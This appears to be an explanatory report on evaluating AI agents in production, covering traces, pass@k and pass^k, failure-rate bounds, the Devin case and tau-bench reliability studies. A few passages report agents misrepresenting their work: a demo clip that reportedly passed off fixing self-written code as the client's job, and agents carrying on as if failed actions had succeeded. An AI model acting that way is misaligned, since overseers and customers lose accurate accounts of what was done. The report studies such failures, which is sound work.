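# Evaluating AI agents in production: traces, baselines and the limits of demonstrations

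## Agents, demonstrations, traces and baselines

Evaluating AI agents in production means recording what they do on real work, judging those records and comparing them with some reference. An agent, in the working definition of Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling an outside service or sending a message. An agent is in production when it is used with real users, real data and real consequences. Anthropic develops the Claude models, and its engineers have watched many teams put agents into production. Its *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that teams get surprisingly far on manual testing and intuition while they build a prototype. But once the agent is live and its use grows, users report that it feels worse after a change, and the team can only guess whether they are right.

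### The agent loop

An agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model can only write, so the software around it turns its output into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model outputs either a message for the user or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the software executes it, appends the result to the prompt and sends the prompt back to the model. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times, and it ends when the model produces a message without requesting another tool call.

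That closing message stops the loop. Control returns to the user and the work counts as complete, whatever the message contains. The basic loop does not check the state of the world against the original request.

Many older automated systems also call a language model and use tools, but they follow a path that a programmer set in advance. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide from December 2024, calls those systems workflows and reserves "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own steps. A tester can read a workflow's possible paths in its code, but has to run an agent to see which path it takes. The guide recommends agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps, and warns that their errors can compound. It also suggests stopping conditions, such as a cap on iterations.

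### Why the same request gives different runs

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the request to the stop. Two runs that start from the same request can differ, and the most familiar reason is deliberate randomness inside the model call. At each step the model computes a score for every token (a word or fragment of a word) in its vocabulary. A formula named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

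$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is a setting called the temperature. The software then typically draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a refund-support agent choosing its next action, with invented scores and each action simplified to a single token. Looking up the order scores 2.5, escalating to a human 1.35, asking a clarifying question 1.0 and denying the request −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9% respectively. In 10,000 runs starting from those scores, the agent would deny the request as its first action about 190 times at a temperature of 1 and about eight times at 0.5.

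On shared servers, the same request can produce different answers even at temperature 0, the setting that makes the software always take the top-scoring token. Computers round when they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of a sum. A server handles requests from many customers in batches, and the size of the batch changes that order. When two tokens have almost the same top score, the small difference can change which one ranks first. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, measured the effect by sending an open model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 of the 1,000 runs began to give his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and further differences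 followed. After the arithmetic routines were rewritten so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the deterministic set-up took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26.

More than a year later, *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still describes the problem in both production and offline settings. Agents are exposed to another source of variation because each pass through the loop resends the previous prompt with something added, and servers save money by reusing the computation for the part they have already processed. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolated this reuse by sending requests one at a time, so that batching could not interfere. The answers repeated token for token when reuse was off, but they can diverge when it is on because the server does the arithmetic differently.

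An agent's behavior would vary even if its model were perfectly repeatable, because the world it acts on changes. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the random seed does not stop a database row from changing or a service from timing out. A policy document may also be updated between runs, or a customer may phrase a follow-up differently. Any of these changes the text the model receives, and therefore the question it is answering.

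### Two runs of a refund agent

This report uses one invented example throughout. An online shop uses an agent to answer customers who write in about their purchases. The agent can look up a customer's orders, read the refund policy, issue a refund and send a reply. It runs 10,000 times a day. This is an ordinary use of agents. *Building effective agents* names customer support, with access to order histories and the power to issue refunds, as one of the two most promising applications its engineers had seen.

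In the good run, a customer writes that the kettle she received on Tuesday has a cracked lid, and asks for her money back. The model reads the shop's instructions, the list of tools and her message, and requests a look-up of her account. The look-up returns one order, for a $38 kettle. The model requests the policy, which allows refunds on damaged goods for 30 days after delivery. It then requests a $38 refund on that order number, and the payment service confirms it. On the last pass, the model writes a short apology with the amount and the date by which she can expect it. That output contains no tool call, so the loop stops.

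The bad run begins with almost the same message from a different customer, who has bought two kettles. One, at $64, arrived undamaged three weeks ago. The other, at $38, arrived on Tuesday with a cracked lid. The look-up returns both orders, the older one first, and the model's refund request carries the older order's number. The payment service accepts the request because the order exists, belongs to this customer and falls inside the 30 days, and the amount matches its price. The agent apologises for the damage and tells the customer that the refund for his kettle is on its way.

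The shop has now paid $26 too much. Its records list an intact kettle as damaged, and the cracked one is still open to a second claim.

Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, describes a similar failure. An automated pipeline matched a client to a near-duplicate record, and every later step fetched data and applied rules for the wrong client. Each step passed its own checks, and the engineers took several days to notice. Pandey is an independent researcher writing about systems he does not name, so the case shows how such a failure can happen but not how common it is.

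### The words for what happened

A trace is the ordered record of a run. It contains the model calls, the tool calls and their results, any errors, and the times and costs. The mistake is easy to find in the trace of the bad run because a look-up that returned two orders is directly followed by a refund request for the wrong one, though neither line looks odd alone. Anthropic faced this limit in its study of agent use, where for most customers it could examine only individual tool calls and could not reconstruct the longer sequences they formed.

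Vocabulary varies between companies. Anthropic's guide to evals calls a run a "trial" and a trace a "transcript". It also uses a helpful term, "outcome", for the state of the environment when the run is over. A flight-booking agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The error in the refund case is a little harder to detect because the database does contain a refund. The guide gives an illustrative automatic test for a refund agent, which requires an identity check, a refund of no more than $100, a confirmation to the customer, a refund marked as processed and a ticket marked as resolved. If the agent had also verified the customer's identity, the bad run could meet every condition, since none of them specifies which order to refund.

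Suppose the company that built the agent shows the good run to the shop's managers. That is a demonstration, meaning one or a few runs chosen to show what an agent can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a defined way of scoring the answers. τ-bench, for instance, gives an agent tasks in retail support and airline booking while a second language model plays the customer. A benchmark improves on a demonstration because nobody picks the flattering runs afterward, but people still write the tasks and the scoring rule, and the rule can pass a bad answer or fail a good one. On the successor benchmark τ²-bench, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 was once marked as failing a flight-booking task because it found a gap in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result than the expected answer.

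A baseline is what an agent's behaviour is compared with. It can be an earlier version of the agent, the agent's own past behaviour, or the same work done without the agent. If the shop finds that 40 of yesterday's 10,000 runs refunded the wrong order, how alarming that is depends on whether last month's version made 10 such mistakes a day or 200, and on how many the shop's human staff used to make.

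People who argue about whether an agent "works" are often answering different questions. One is whether the agent can do the task at all. The good run shows that it can complete a simple refund, and a demonstration is a sensible way to show this. Another is how often the agent does the task. Answering that requires many runs and a stated criterion of failure, and the failure rate is the share of runs that fail by that criterion. Anthropic's guide makes the same distinction when it says that tasks which once tested ["Can we do this at all?"](#) can later test whether the agent still does them reliably.

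A pass-or-fail score counts all failures the same, even though some do more harm than others. An agent that needlessly asks for an order number delays the customer by a minute, whereas refunding the wrong order loses money and leaves false records, and the error may go unnoticed until an accountant finds it or a customer complains. Estimating operating risk therefore requires knowing what the failures were as well as how often they occurred.

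### Why the bad run looks healthy

Operators of ordinary software watch whether a service is up, how fast it responds and how often it returns an error. Here are those measurements for the two kettle runs, with made-up but plausible timings.

| Signal | Good run | Bad run |
|---|---|---|
| Service available | Yes | Yes |
| Time to finish | 9 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Tool calls that returned an error | 0 | 0 |
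| Refund processed | Yes | Yes |
| Ticket status | Resolved | Resolved |
| Order refunded | The cracked kettle | The intact kettle |

Only the last row separates them, and it is the one row that nobody can fill in without knowing what the customer meant.

A software error occurs when a component fails to carry out another component's request, as when a look-up times out or a payment service rejects a malformed request. Such failures usually produce an error code or a log entry. In a wrong action, every component carries out its request, but the request itself was a mistake. Either can happen without the other. If a look-up times out but the agent tries again and refunds the right customer the right amount, the error count goes up although the run was fine.

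*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) describes this gap for machine-learning systems generally. A system can stay available and return technically valid responses while the quality of its output declines, which the paper calls a silent failure. For agents, it adds that checking only the final response is not enough, since a correct answer may hide unnecessary tool calls, endless looping or an unsafe action. In an example from Pandey, a tool that supplied customer profiles began timing out, and the system fell back on old or default values in the right format. Downstream rules treated these values as complete, so they approved requests they should have refused, while the logs showed no failures.

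### Where the practice comes from

The methods come from three older practices. Engineers developed distributed tracing when companies split large applications into many small services, and one click might pass through dozens of them. They attached a shared identifier to each request so that they could reconstruct its path and find the slow or broken step. An agent's trace has the same form, with model calls among the services. Acceptance testing contributed the practice of agreeing on tests before a customer takes delivery of software. It suits programs that return the same output for the same input, which agents do not always do. Monitoring of machine-learning models contributed the idea of checking quality after release, because the data a model receives can move away from the data it learned from. Monitoring is less settled than the number of products on sale might suggest. Naveed and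 colleagues reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring approach or tool. Of those 78, 45 offered no formal evaluation, 24 tested the approach or tool offline or under controlled conditions, and nine tested it in live production.

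## What a successful demonstration can and cannot show

The successful run shows the shop's managers that the agent can refund a cracked kettle, at least when the customer has one order and every tool responds. They can't estimate a failure rate from it, because the company chose what they saw. It may have recorded several attempts and kept the best. It certainly chose the request and the conditions, which were a clearly worded message, a tidy test account and a working payment service.

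If the company kept recording until one attempt succeeded, the managers would have seen a good run whether the agent succeeds nine times in ten or once in fifty. The weaker agent would have failed about 49 times on average before that run, but nobody showed the managers the discarded attempts.

### One good take, or five in a row

Let $p$ be the probability that a single run succeeds at a given task. A run then fails with probability $1-p$, and if runs are independent, $k$ of them all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. In every other case at least one succeeds, which gives the first of two standard measures:

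$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

The second measure, pass^k, is the probability that all $k$ runs succeed:

$$\text{pass}^k = p^k$$

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, credit pass@k to work on code generation and pass^k to τ-bench, a benchmark of retail and airline tasks.

| Success probability of one run | At least one of five succeeds | All five succeed |
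|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 0.6 | 99% | 8% |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | 59% |
| 0.99 | over 99.9% | 95% |

A company whose agent handles a request correctly 60% of the time is almost sure to get at least one good recording in five takes. The same agent would handle that request correctly for five customers in a row only 8% of the time.

*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, states that pass^k can be read as a forecast of fresh attempts only if the attempts are independent and have the same chance of success, with the task and configuration fixed. These conditions often don't hold in production. An outage can make many runs fail at once, and when a customer complains about a wrong answer, the agent's next attempt starts from a conversation that already contains its first mistake.

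Testers have to estimate $p$, and the obvious method tends to overstate the agent's reliability. If an agent succeeds in six runs out of ten, putting 0.6 into the formula gives a pass^5 of 7.8%. The usual estimator instead counts sets of runs. Of the 252 possible sets of five runs from the ten, six contain only successes, which gives 2.4%. Milletarì and Kundu explain that the first method gives too high a result on average because of the shape of $p^k$. A lucky count raises the result by more than an equally unlucky one lowers it.

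### Why the average success rate can mislead

Both formulas apply to one task at a time. Two agents could each succeed in 60% of runs, the first with a 60% chance on every task and the second with a 100% chance on half of the tasks and a 20% chance on the other half. Pass^5 is 8% for the first agent. For the second, it is 100% on the easy tasks and 0.03% on the hard ones, which averages to 50%. Pass@5 is 99% for the first agent and 84% for the second. Applying the formulas to the second agent's overall 60% rate would therefore understate its pass^5 and overstate its pass@5. Computing each measure per task before averaging avoids both errors.

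*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 507 simulated business tasks, including refunds, and ran each task 20 times. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs. If every run had an independent 66.5% chance of success, the chance of succeeding in all 20 runs of a task would be 0.03%, but the paper's estimate of that chance, called pass^20, is 47.53%.

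The shop would probably prefer the second agent if the shop can tell easy requests from hard ones, because it could then send the hard half to its staff. If it can't, each new customer faces the same 60% chance with either agent.

An agent's average success rate also depends on the mix of tasks, and whoever picks the tasks for a demonstration chooses that mix. Milletarì and Kundu give an example in which an agent has a 0.2 chance of success on a hard task and a 0.8 chance on an easy one. The same agent succeeds 35% of the time if the hard task makes up three-quarters of the work, and 65% of the time if the easy task does.

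### Long runs

Demonstrations tend to be short, and an agent is more likely to fail on a longer run. If an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99, and one wrong step ruins the run, a ten-step run succeeds 90% of the time and a 100-step run succeeds 37% of the time ($0.99^{100}$).

This calculation is popular but easy to misuse, because it assumes that steps are independent and that the agent never recovers from an error. An agent that notices and repairs half of its errors effectively gets 99.5% of steps right, which raises the 100-step figure to 61%. If it repairs nine errors in ten, the figure is 90%.

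How well agents recover therefore matters, and Li and colleagues offer partial evidence. They sorted failed runs by their most visible symptom. Averaged over 14 models, in about 80% of failures the agent did not recover from a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful look-up, and sometimes it carried on as if the action had worked. This makes the no-recovery assumption look more reasonable. But when an agent does recover, the run usually succeeds, so a breakdown of failures cannot give the recovery rate.

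The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful, because they may cluster in a few bad runs. More runs would then be free of errors than the formula implies. In the extreme case, an agent that averages one wrong step in 100 could get every step wrong in one run out of 100 and make no errors in the other 99. In Pandey's case of the near-duplicate client record, however, the output grew more coherent after the first mistake, and a count of wrong steps in that run would find just one.

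### What a clean set of tests rules out

The managers might reasonably ask for more runs, chosen in advance this time, with none discarded. Suppose every one succeeds. Let $f$ be the true failure rate. The chance of $n$ clean runs is $(1-f)^n$, and the usual convention is to rule out any rate that would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting $(1-f)^n = 0.05$ and solving gives the upper bound:

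$$f = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The approximation is poor for small $n$. After ten clean runs it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%. After one clean run the exact bound is 95%, so a single success, even an honestly chosen one, rules out almost nothing. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 300 clean runs, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

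Milletarì and Kundu point out that the standard formula for uncertainty gives an error of zero when an agent succeeds in every trial. This can mislead anyone who relies on software to report the uncertainty, because a perfect record does not establish that the agent always succeeds.

Suppose the shop's agent refunds the wrong order in 0.1% of runs. A test of 300 runs would have a 74% chance ($0.999^{300}$) of showing no wrong refunds. At 10,000 runs a day, the same agent would make an average of ten wrong refunds a day.

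This arithmetic assumes that the tests resemble the work. If 2% of the shop's customers have two similar orders, and the agent picks the wrong one for 5% of them, that gives the 0.1% failure rate. But if the testers wrote all of their cases around customers with a single order, the mistake could never occur in testing. After 10,000 runs without a failure, they would calculate an upper bound of 0.03%, and the rate in production would be more than three times as high.

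Running the same few cases over and over does not help much either. If testers draw $M$ tasks at random from the real work and run each one $N$ times, the variance of the average success rate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar p) = \frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{q}{NM}$$

where $\tau^2$ measures how much the tasks differ in difficulty and $q$ measures how much the runs of a typical task vary. Extra runs shrink only the second term. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu found a standard error of 0.073. Someone who treated the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would have reported 0.025. Even the formula assumes that the tasks are a random draw, and more attempts cannot repair an unrepresentative set.

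Deliberately selecting test cases can help testers find failures. Suppose they suspect that the agent mishandles customers with two orders, and it does issue a wrong refund in 5% of those cases. Testing 59 such customers gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong refund, while testers drawing customers at random would need about 3,000. They should not report 5% as the overall failure rate, because only one customer in 50 has two orders.

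### Frequency and severity

Ten wrong refunds a day may or may not be tolerable, and the count alone cannot settle it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow a definition that risk analysts have used since the 1980s. They define a violation as a run that breaks a set constraint, such as a ban on destructive operations, and calculate

$$\text{risk} = P(\text{violation}) \times E[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

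The second factor is the average severity of the violations that occur. The same multiplication applies to failures of any kind. The following example uses invented figures for the shop.

| Failure | Share of runs | Average per day | Cost of each | Average cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless request for an order number | 2% | 200 | $0.50 | $100 |
| Refund of the wrong order | 0.1% | 10 | $26 | $260 |
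| Repeated refunds until someone stops the agent | 0.001% | 0.1 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The rarest failure is the most expensive, and a test of 300 runs would miss it 99.7% of the time. Its average daily cost also doesn't describe a typical day, because it costs nothing on nine days out of ten.

For this reason Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have a high average score. But their severity scale gives a high-severity violation only four times the weight of a low-severity one (1 against 0.25), while the costs in the table differ by a factor of 40,000. A business that uses the formula needs to supply its own costs, and some harms, such as a privacy breach, have no obvious price.

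### Devin, from launch video to merge rates

The history of the coding agent Devin illustrates these points. The startup Cognition announced Devin on 12 March 2024. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) presented recordings of Devin succeeding at several tasks, including building and publishing a website, fixing a logarithm bug in a Python algebra library, and doing a paid job from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers.

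Further down the page, the same post reported Devin's success rate on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from open-source software projects. Devin resolved 13.86% of a random quarter of the tasks, a large advance on the previous best of 1.96%. The logarithm bug also came from SWE-bench. Someone who watched only that clip would see Devin succeed but not learn that it failed about six in seven of the tasks tested.

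In April 2024 Carl Brown, a software developer with a YouTube channel, argued that in the Upwork clip Devin had not done the job the client advertised, and had instead fixed errors in code that it wrote itself. TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks* reports this, and adds that the client later supported him. A recording proves success only if somebody checks the result against the original request, and if Brown and the client are right, this clip did not prove that Devin could do even that job.

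Devin went on general sale in December 2024. The following month, Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) described a trial in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*. They ran it at Answer.AI, a research lab with no stated tie to Cognition. The first task, moving data from a Notion database into a Google Sheet, took about an hour and needed a person for only a few minutes. Whitaker then had Devin build a tracker of planetary positions, using only his phone to direct it. Both tasks succeeded, but by the formula above, two successes in two runs rule out only failure rates higher than 78%.

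Over the month the team gave Devin 20 tasks. It recorded three successes, 14 failures and three inconclusive results, and the table of tasks at the end of the post matches those totals. TweakTown's 85% failure rate counts the inconclusive results as failures. The team found no pattern that predicted which tasks would work, so it could not give Devin only the tasks likely to succeed.

Several of Devin's failures wasted hours of work or were not obvious at first. Devin spent over a day trying to deploy several applications in a way that the hosting service did not support. On another task, a member of the team worked through Devin's attempts for several hours, gave up and wrote the feature in about 90 minutes. A website theme looked right until somebody tried to change it and found that the colours on screen were the defaults.

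Even in a random sample of twenty tasks, which is small, three successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%. But the team picked these tasks, and some depended on its in-house tools. It also graded the results itself, and one of the three successes was a research task whose code was not entirely correct. Still, *Testing Devin* (2024), an engineer's account of a trial at the company Liquid AI, reports similarly discouraging results, with one full success and one partial success in ten tasks.

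Liquid AI kept its subscription, and in *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025) the same engineer later reported getting more out of Devin by expecting it to complete 30–50% of a job and by splitting up large tasks. Cognition reported in *Devin's 2025 Performance Review* (November 2025) that customers merged, or accepted, 67% of Devin's pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase), up from 34% a year earlier. The company described Devin as strong on tasks with clear requirements and checkable results, and weak on ambiguous ones.

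Outside counts of Devin's merge rate are broadly similar, but they vary with which pull requests are included. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 4,827 of Devin's pull requests on GitHub and found that 53.8% were merged. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) started from the same dataset but included only closed pull requests, in projects with permissive licences, that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on. It found that 61.6% were merged. Amplifying's *Devin*, a page that tracks public GitHub activity, gives 70.4% for eight weeks from late August 2026. An earlier Amplifying count gave 60.3% for the eight weeks from 22 June.

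There has very likely been progress since Answer.AI's three in 20, but comparing that result with any of these figures does not measure it. The tasks and the criterion are different, and users have learned which tasks to assign. Amplifying notes that a merge does not show that the code is correct, and 86.9% of the merged pull requests in its latest count had no review on record.

### What demonstrations are good for

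Demonstrations are still useful, partly because they take little effort. A demonstration takes one run and one attentive viewer, while a bound of 0.1% on the failure rate takes about 3,000 runs and someone to grade each one. A buyer comparing ten products cannot do that for every product, but can easily drop any that cannot produce even one good run.

A single success also shows that a task is possible. Devin's Upwork clip had problems, but according to the launch post the agent resolved 13.86% of SWE-bench, so it had clearly done things that earlier systems could not. Failed attempts are much weaker evidence that a task is impossible, because an agent that fails ten times may still succeed on the 11th. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calls pass@k an optimistic bound on what a model can do and pass^k a pessimistic one. Developers can use the gap between one-run success and pass@k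 to identify tasks that the agent can solve but does not solve consistently, and further training may help with those.

For some work, pass@k is the right measure. A programmer with good automated tests can let an agent try five times and keep an attempt that passes. This requires a reliable check that is easy to run, and failed attempts must do no harm. The shop cannot use its agent this way because it cannot issue five refunds and keep only the correct one.

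Demonstrations are strongest as evidence of danger. A single run in which the agent refunds a stranger's order proves that the shop's safeguards can fail, and the shop doesn't need to know the failure rate before fixing them.

Production records are also selective, and a cautious operator can make an agent look less capable than it is. If the shop sends every customer with two orders to its staff, its traces won't show whether the agent could have handled those cases. Anthropic's study of agent use suggests that some autonomy does go unused in this way. The shop could find out inexpensively whether a proper test is worth paying for by trying the agent on a few of the cases its staff now handle, with the payment service disconnected.

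## Experiments that repeat runs and change the conditions

Testers can measure what one good run doesn't show by giving an agent the same task several times, or by changing one condition and repeating the task. For customer service, much of this work builds on τ-bench, the retail and airline benchmark that introduced pass^k.

### How τ-bench scores a conversation

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) contains 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In each, a language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent can't see. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The agent talks to the customer, follows a written policy and calls tools that read or change a simulated database. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct final state and searches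 the agent's messages for required facts, such as an amount of money.

This check would catch the shop's wrong refund, because the database would record it against the intact kettle. But it needs somebody to write down the right answer beforehand, which nobody does for a real customer. It can also miss a breach of procedure, such as an agent issuing a return without asking the customer to confirm it.

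The best agent in 2024, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, succeeded in about 61% of retail runs and 35% of airline runs. Its pass^8 in retail, the chance of succeeding in all eight runs of a task, was below 25%. If every retail task had a 61% chance of success on each run, pass^8 would have been only about 2%, so the tasks must have differed a lot in difficulty. Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to 0 and the simulated customer's to 1, so differences in the customer's wording probably caused much of the variation between runs.

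They also read 40 failed retail runs. Four failed because of mistakes in the customer's instruction. In just over half of the other 36, the agent gave the customer wrong information or made the kettle mistake of putting wrong details into a tool call.

### Higher scores on the successors

Later versions made the conversations more varied. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), τ²-bench adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can also use tools, as people do when they troubleshoot a phone with a support agent. τ-trait gives the simulated customers different personas and, according to *CAST* (2026), has 218 tasks across retail, airlines, telecom and telehealth.

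Scores have risen a lot, but most published scores are averages. Codesota, a site that collects benchmark results, lists an unverified 89.7% for the model GLM-5 on τ²-bench, so its pass^8 could be anywhere from 42% to 89.7%. In June 2026, LLM Stats listed four scores on the newer τ³-bench, all reported by the models' developers. The highest was 72.9%. Some organisers still reward repeated success. CAR-bench, a 2026 agent competition, announced that pass^3 would count towards the ranking in one of its tracks.

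An audit of the original benchmark found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. The best airline score in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), 54%, is based on all 50 tasks, including those with errors. According to Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline*, the same leaderboard withdrew one agent's results in December 2025 because the agent's file of worked examples contained tasks from the test.

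### The same task five times

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University ran the broadest of these experiments. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on the 26 airline tasks that survived the audit and on 165 tasks from GAIA. GAIA's tasks are factual questions that take several steps to answer, such as browsing the web, reading a file and running code. The team ran each task five times and calculated twelve metrics in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

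The main consistency metric covers outcomes. It is the average, over all tasks, of

$$(2p-1)^2$$

where $p$ is the share of runs that succeed on the task. A task that an agent solves in nine runs out of ten scores $(1.8-1)^2 = 0.64$. A task that it fails every time scores 1, and one that it solves half the time scores 0. The metric therefore measures repeatability and not success. It does separate the two agents from the previous section that both succeed in 60% of runs. The one with a 60% chance on every task scores 0.04, while the one that always solves half of the tasks and solves the rest 20% of the time scores 0.68.

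With as few as five runs, the formula tends to score agents too high. A task with a 50% chance of success should score 0, but five runs cannot split evenly between success and failure. Two or three successes score 0.04, and more lopsided results raise the average to 0.2.

Outcome consistency was modest for all 15 models, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions from run to run, but in a different order. How much computing they used also varied a lot, especially on GAIA.

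Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, which makes their runs differ. Temperature settings may also have contributed. The team set the temperature to 0 where it could, but reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, ran on default settings because providers don't let users change their temperature. Some of the newer models may therefore have had a source of randomness that the older ones lacked.

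### Broken tools, renamed fields and reworded requests

The three robustness metrics all compare the success rate under changed conditions with the normal one:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{success rate under changed conditions}}{\text{normal success rate}},\ 1\right)$$

An agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. So does one that drops from 40% to 36%.

In fault injection, software between the agent and its tools deliberately makes some calls fail. Each call had a 20% chance of a fault. Timeouts made up 30% of the faults, server errors 25%, refusals for sending too many requests 20% and network failures 15%. The remaining 10% were incomplete, malformed or empty replies. Most models scored close to 1, which seems to suggest that agents cope well with outages.

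The test may have exposed agents to too few faults to show that. In the paper's pseudocode, the software retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error, and the retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. If 20% of calls fail at first, only $0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3$, or 2.1%, would end in a lasting fault. An agent that makes ten calls would have an 81% chance of seeing no lasting faults.

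Most of the injected faults also show up as errors, and an agent may cope worse with a reply that looks normal. In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 150 support tasks at a simulated online shop for computer parts. In one task, a customer asked about graphics cards from Vortex Labs, which the shop's database listed as "VortexLabs". Three models searched for the name with the space, got no results and told the customer that the shop did not carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as suspicious and searched another way. No tool had failed, so Princeton-style fault injection would not have produced this case.

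For the second robustness metric, Rabanser and colleagues changed the format of the tools while keeping the meaning. For example, a field called "flight_number" became "flightNumber", and "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM". Most models again scored near the maximum. The team says its changes cover only part of what agents meet in deployment, where a supplier may replace a whole version of its service.

Rewording the requests produced larger differences between the models. GPT-4o rewrote each task five times in the style of a hurried person, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Most of the leading models performed only slightly worse on τ-bench, but several performed much worse on GAIA. The paper's explanation is that an airline agent in τ-bench has only a few valid actions to choose from, whereas an agent searching the open web for GAIA can misread a question slightly and spend the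 whole run on the wrong search.

Some of the loss could come from rewordings that drop details the task needs. In one printed example, a traveller's three checked bags become "a few bags with me---three total", which omits that the bags are checked, a detail that affects the booking. This example was reworded more heavily than the texts used for the main results, but the only filtering the paper describes removes stray formatting and very short texts, so it would not catch a lost detail.

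### Asking the agent how confident it is

Even an agent that fails often can be useful if its operator can tell which runs to check. After each run the Princeton team asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They scored the answers with a version of the Brier score, an old measure from weather forecasting:

$$\text{score} = 1-\text{average of }(c-y)^2$$

Here $c$ is the stated confidence as a fraction, and $y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Suppose three agents each succeed in six of ten runs.

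| Confidence the agent states | Score |
|---|---|
| 90% after every run | 0.67 |
| 60% after every run | 0.76 |
| 90% after each success, 10% after each failure | 0.99 |

The second agent is perfectly calibrated, meaning its stated confidence matches its success rate. But the shop can't use the agent's ratings to work out which four refunds to check. That requires discrimination, the ability to give failures lower ratings than successes.

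Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, above all in Claude models. Discrimination generally improved from a low level on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. For most models on τ-bench, setting aside the least confident runs worked no better than setting aside runs at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. Even good ratings would come too late to stop a refund, because the agent gives them after the run. The shop would have to hold each payment until the rating arrived.

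### Counting violations

For the safety metrics, GPT-4o judged each trace against a list of rules. On τ-bench, these included verifying the customer's identity and refunding the right amount. The safety score is 1 minus the risk defined in the previous section, so an agent that commits one violation of the highest severity in 100 tasks still scores 0.99. The team keeps safety out of the overall average, where such a violation would be hard to notice, and recommends treating safety as a separate, hard constraint that any decline would break.

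Recent models committed far fewer violations than older ones, and severe violations were rare. The most common kind was a wrong charge or refund. These counts include any errors the judge model made, and the sample is small for rare events. Running 26 tasks five times each gives 130 runs, and even if none contained a severe violation, the bound from the previous section would rule out only rates above about 2.3%.

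### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

The study's main claim is that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases while overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The overall reliability score is the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores. It rose so little partly because two-ninths of it comes from tests with faults and altered formats, and most models were already near the maximum on both.

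Outcome consistency can also stay the same while an agent improves on every task. In a hypothetical example, an agent attempts each of ten tasks five times.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Successes on each of five easier tasks | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Successes on each of five harder tasks | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Average success rate | 30% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.52 | 0.52 |
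| Success rate on tasks solved at least twice | 60% | 80% |
| Share of tasks solved in all five runs | 0% | 50% |

The newer model has become dependable on the easier tasks and now solves the harder ones some of the time. The older model always failed those harder tasks, so it received full marks for consistency on them. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that low accuracy can produce consistent failure, but they argue that reliability still needs its own measurement because two models with the same accuracy may fail in very different ways, as the two agents with a 60% success rate do.

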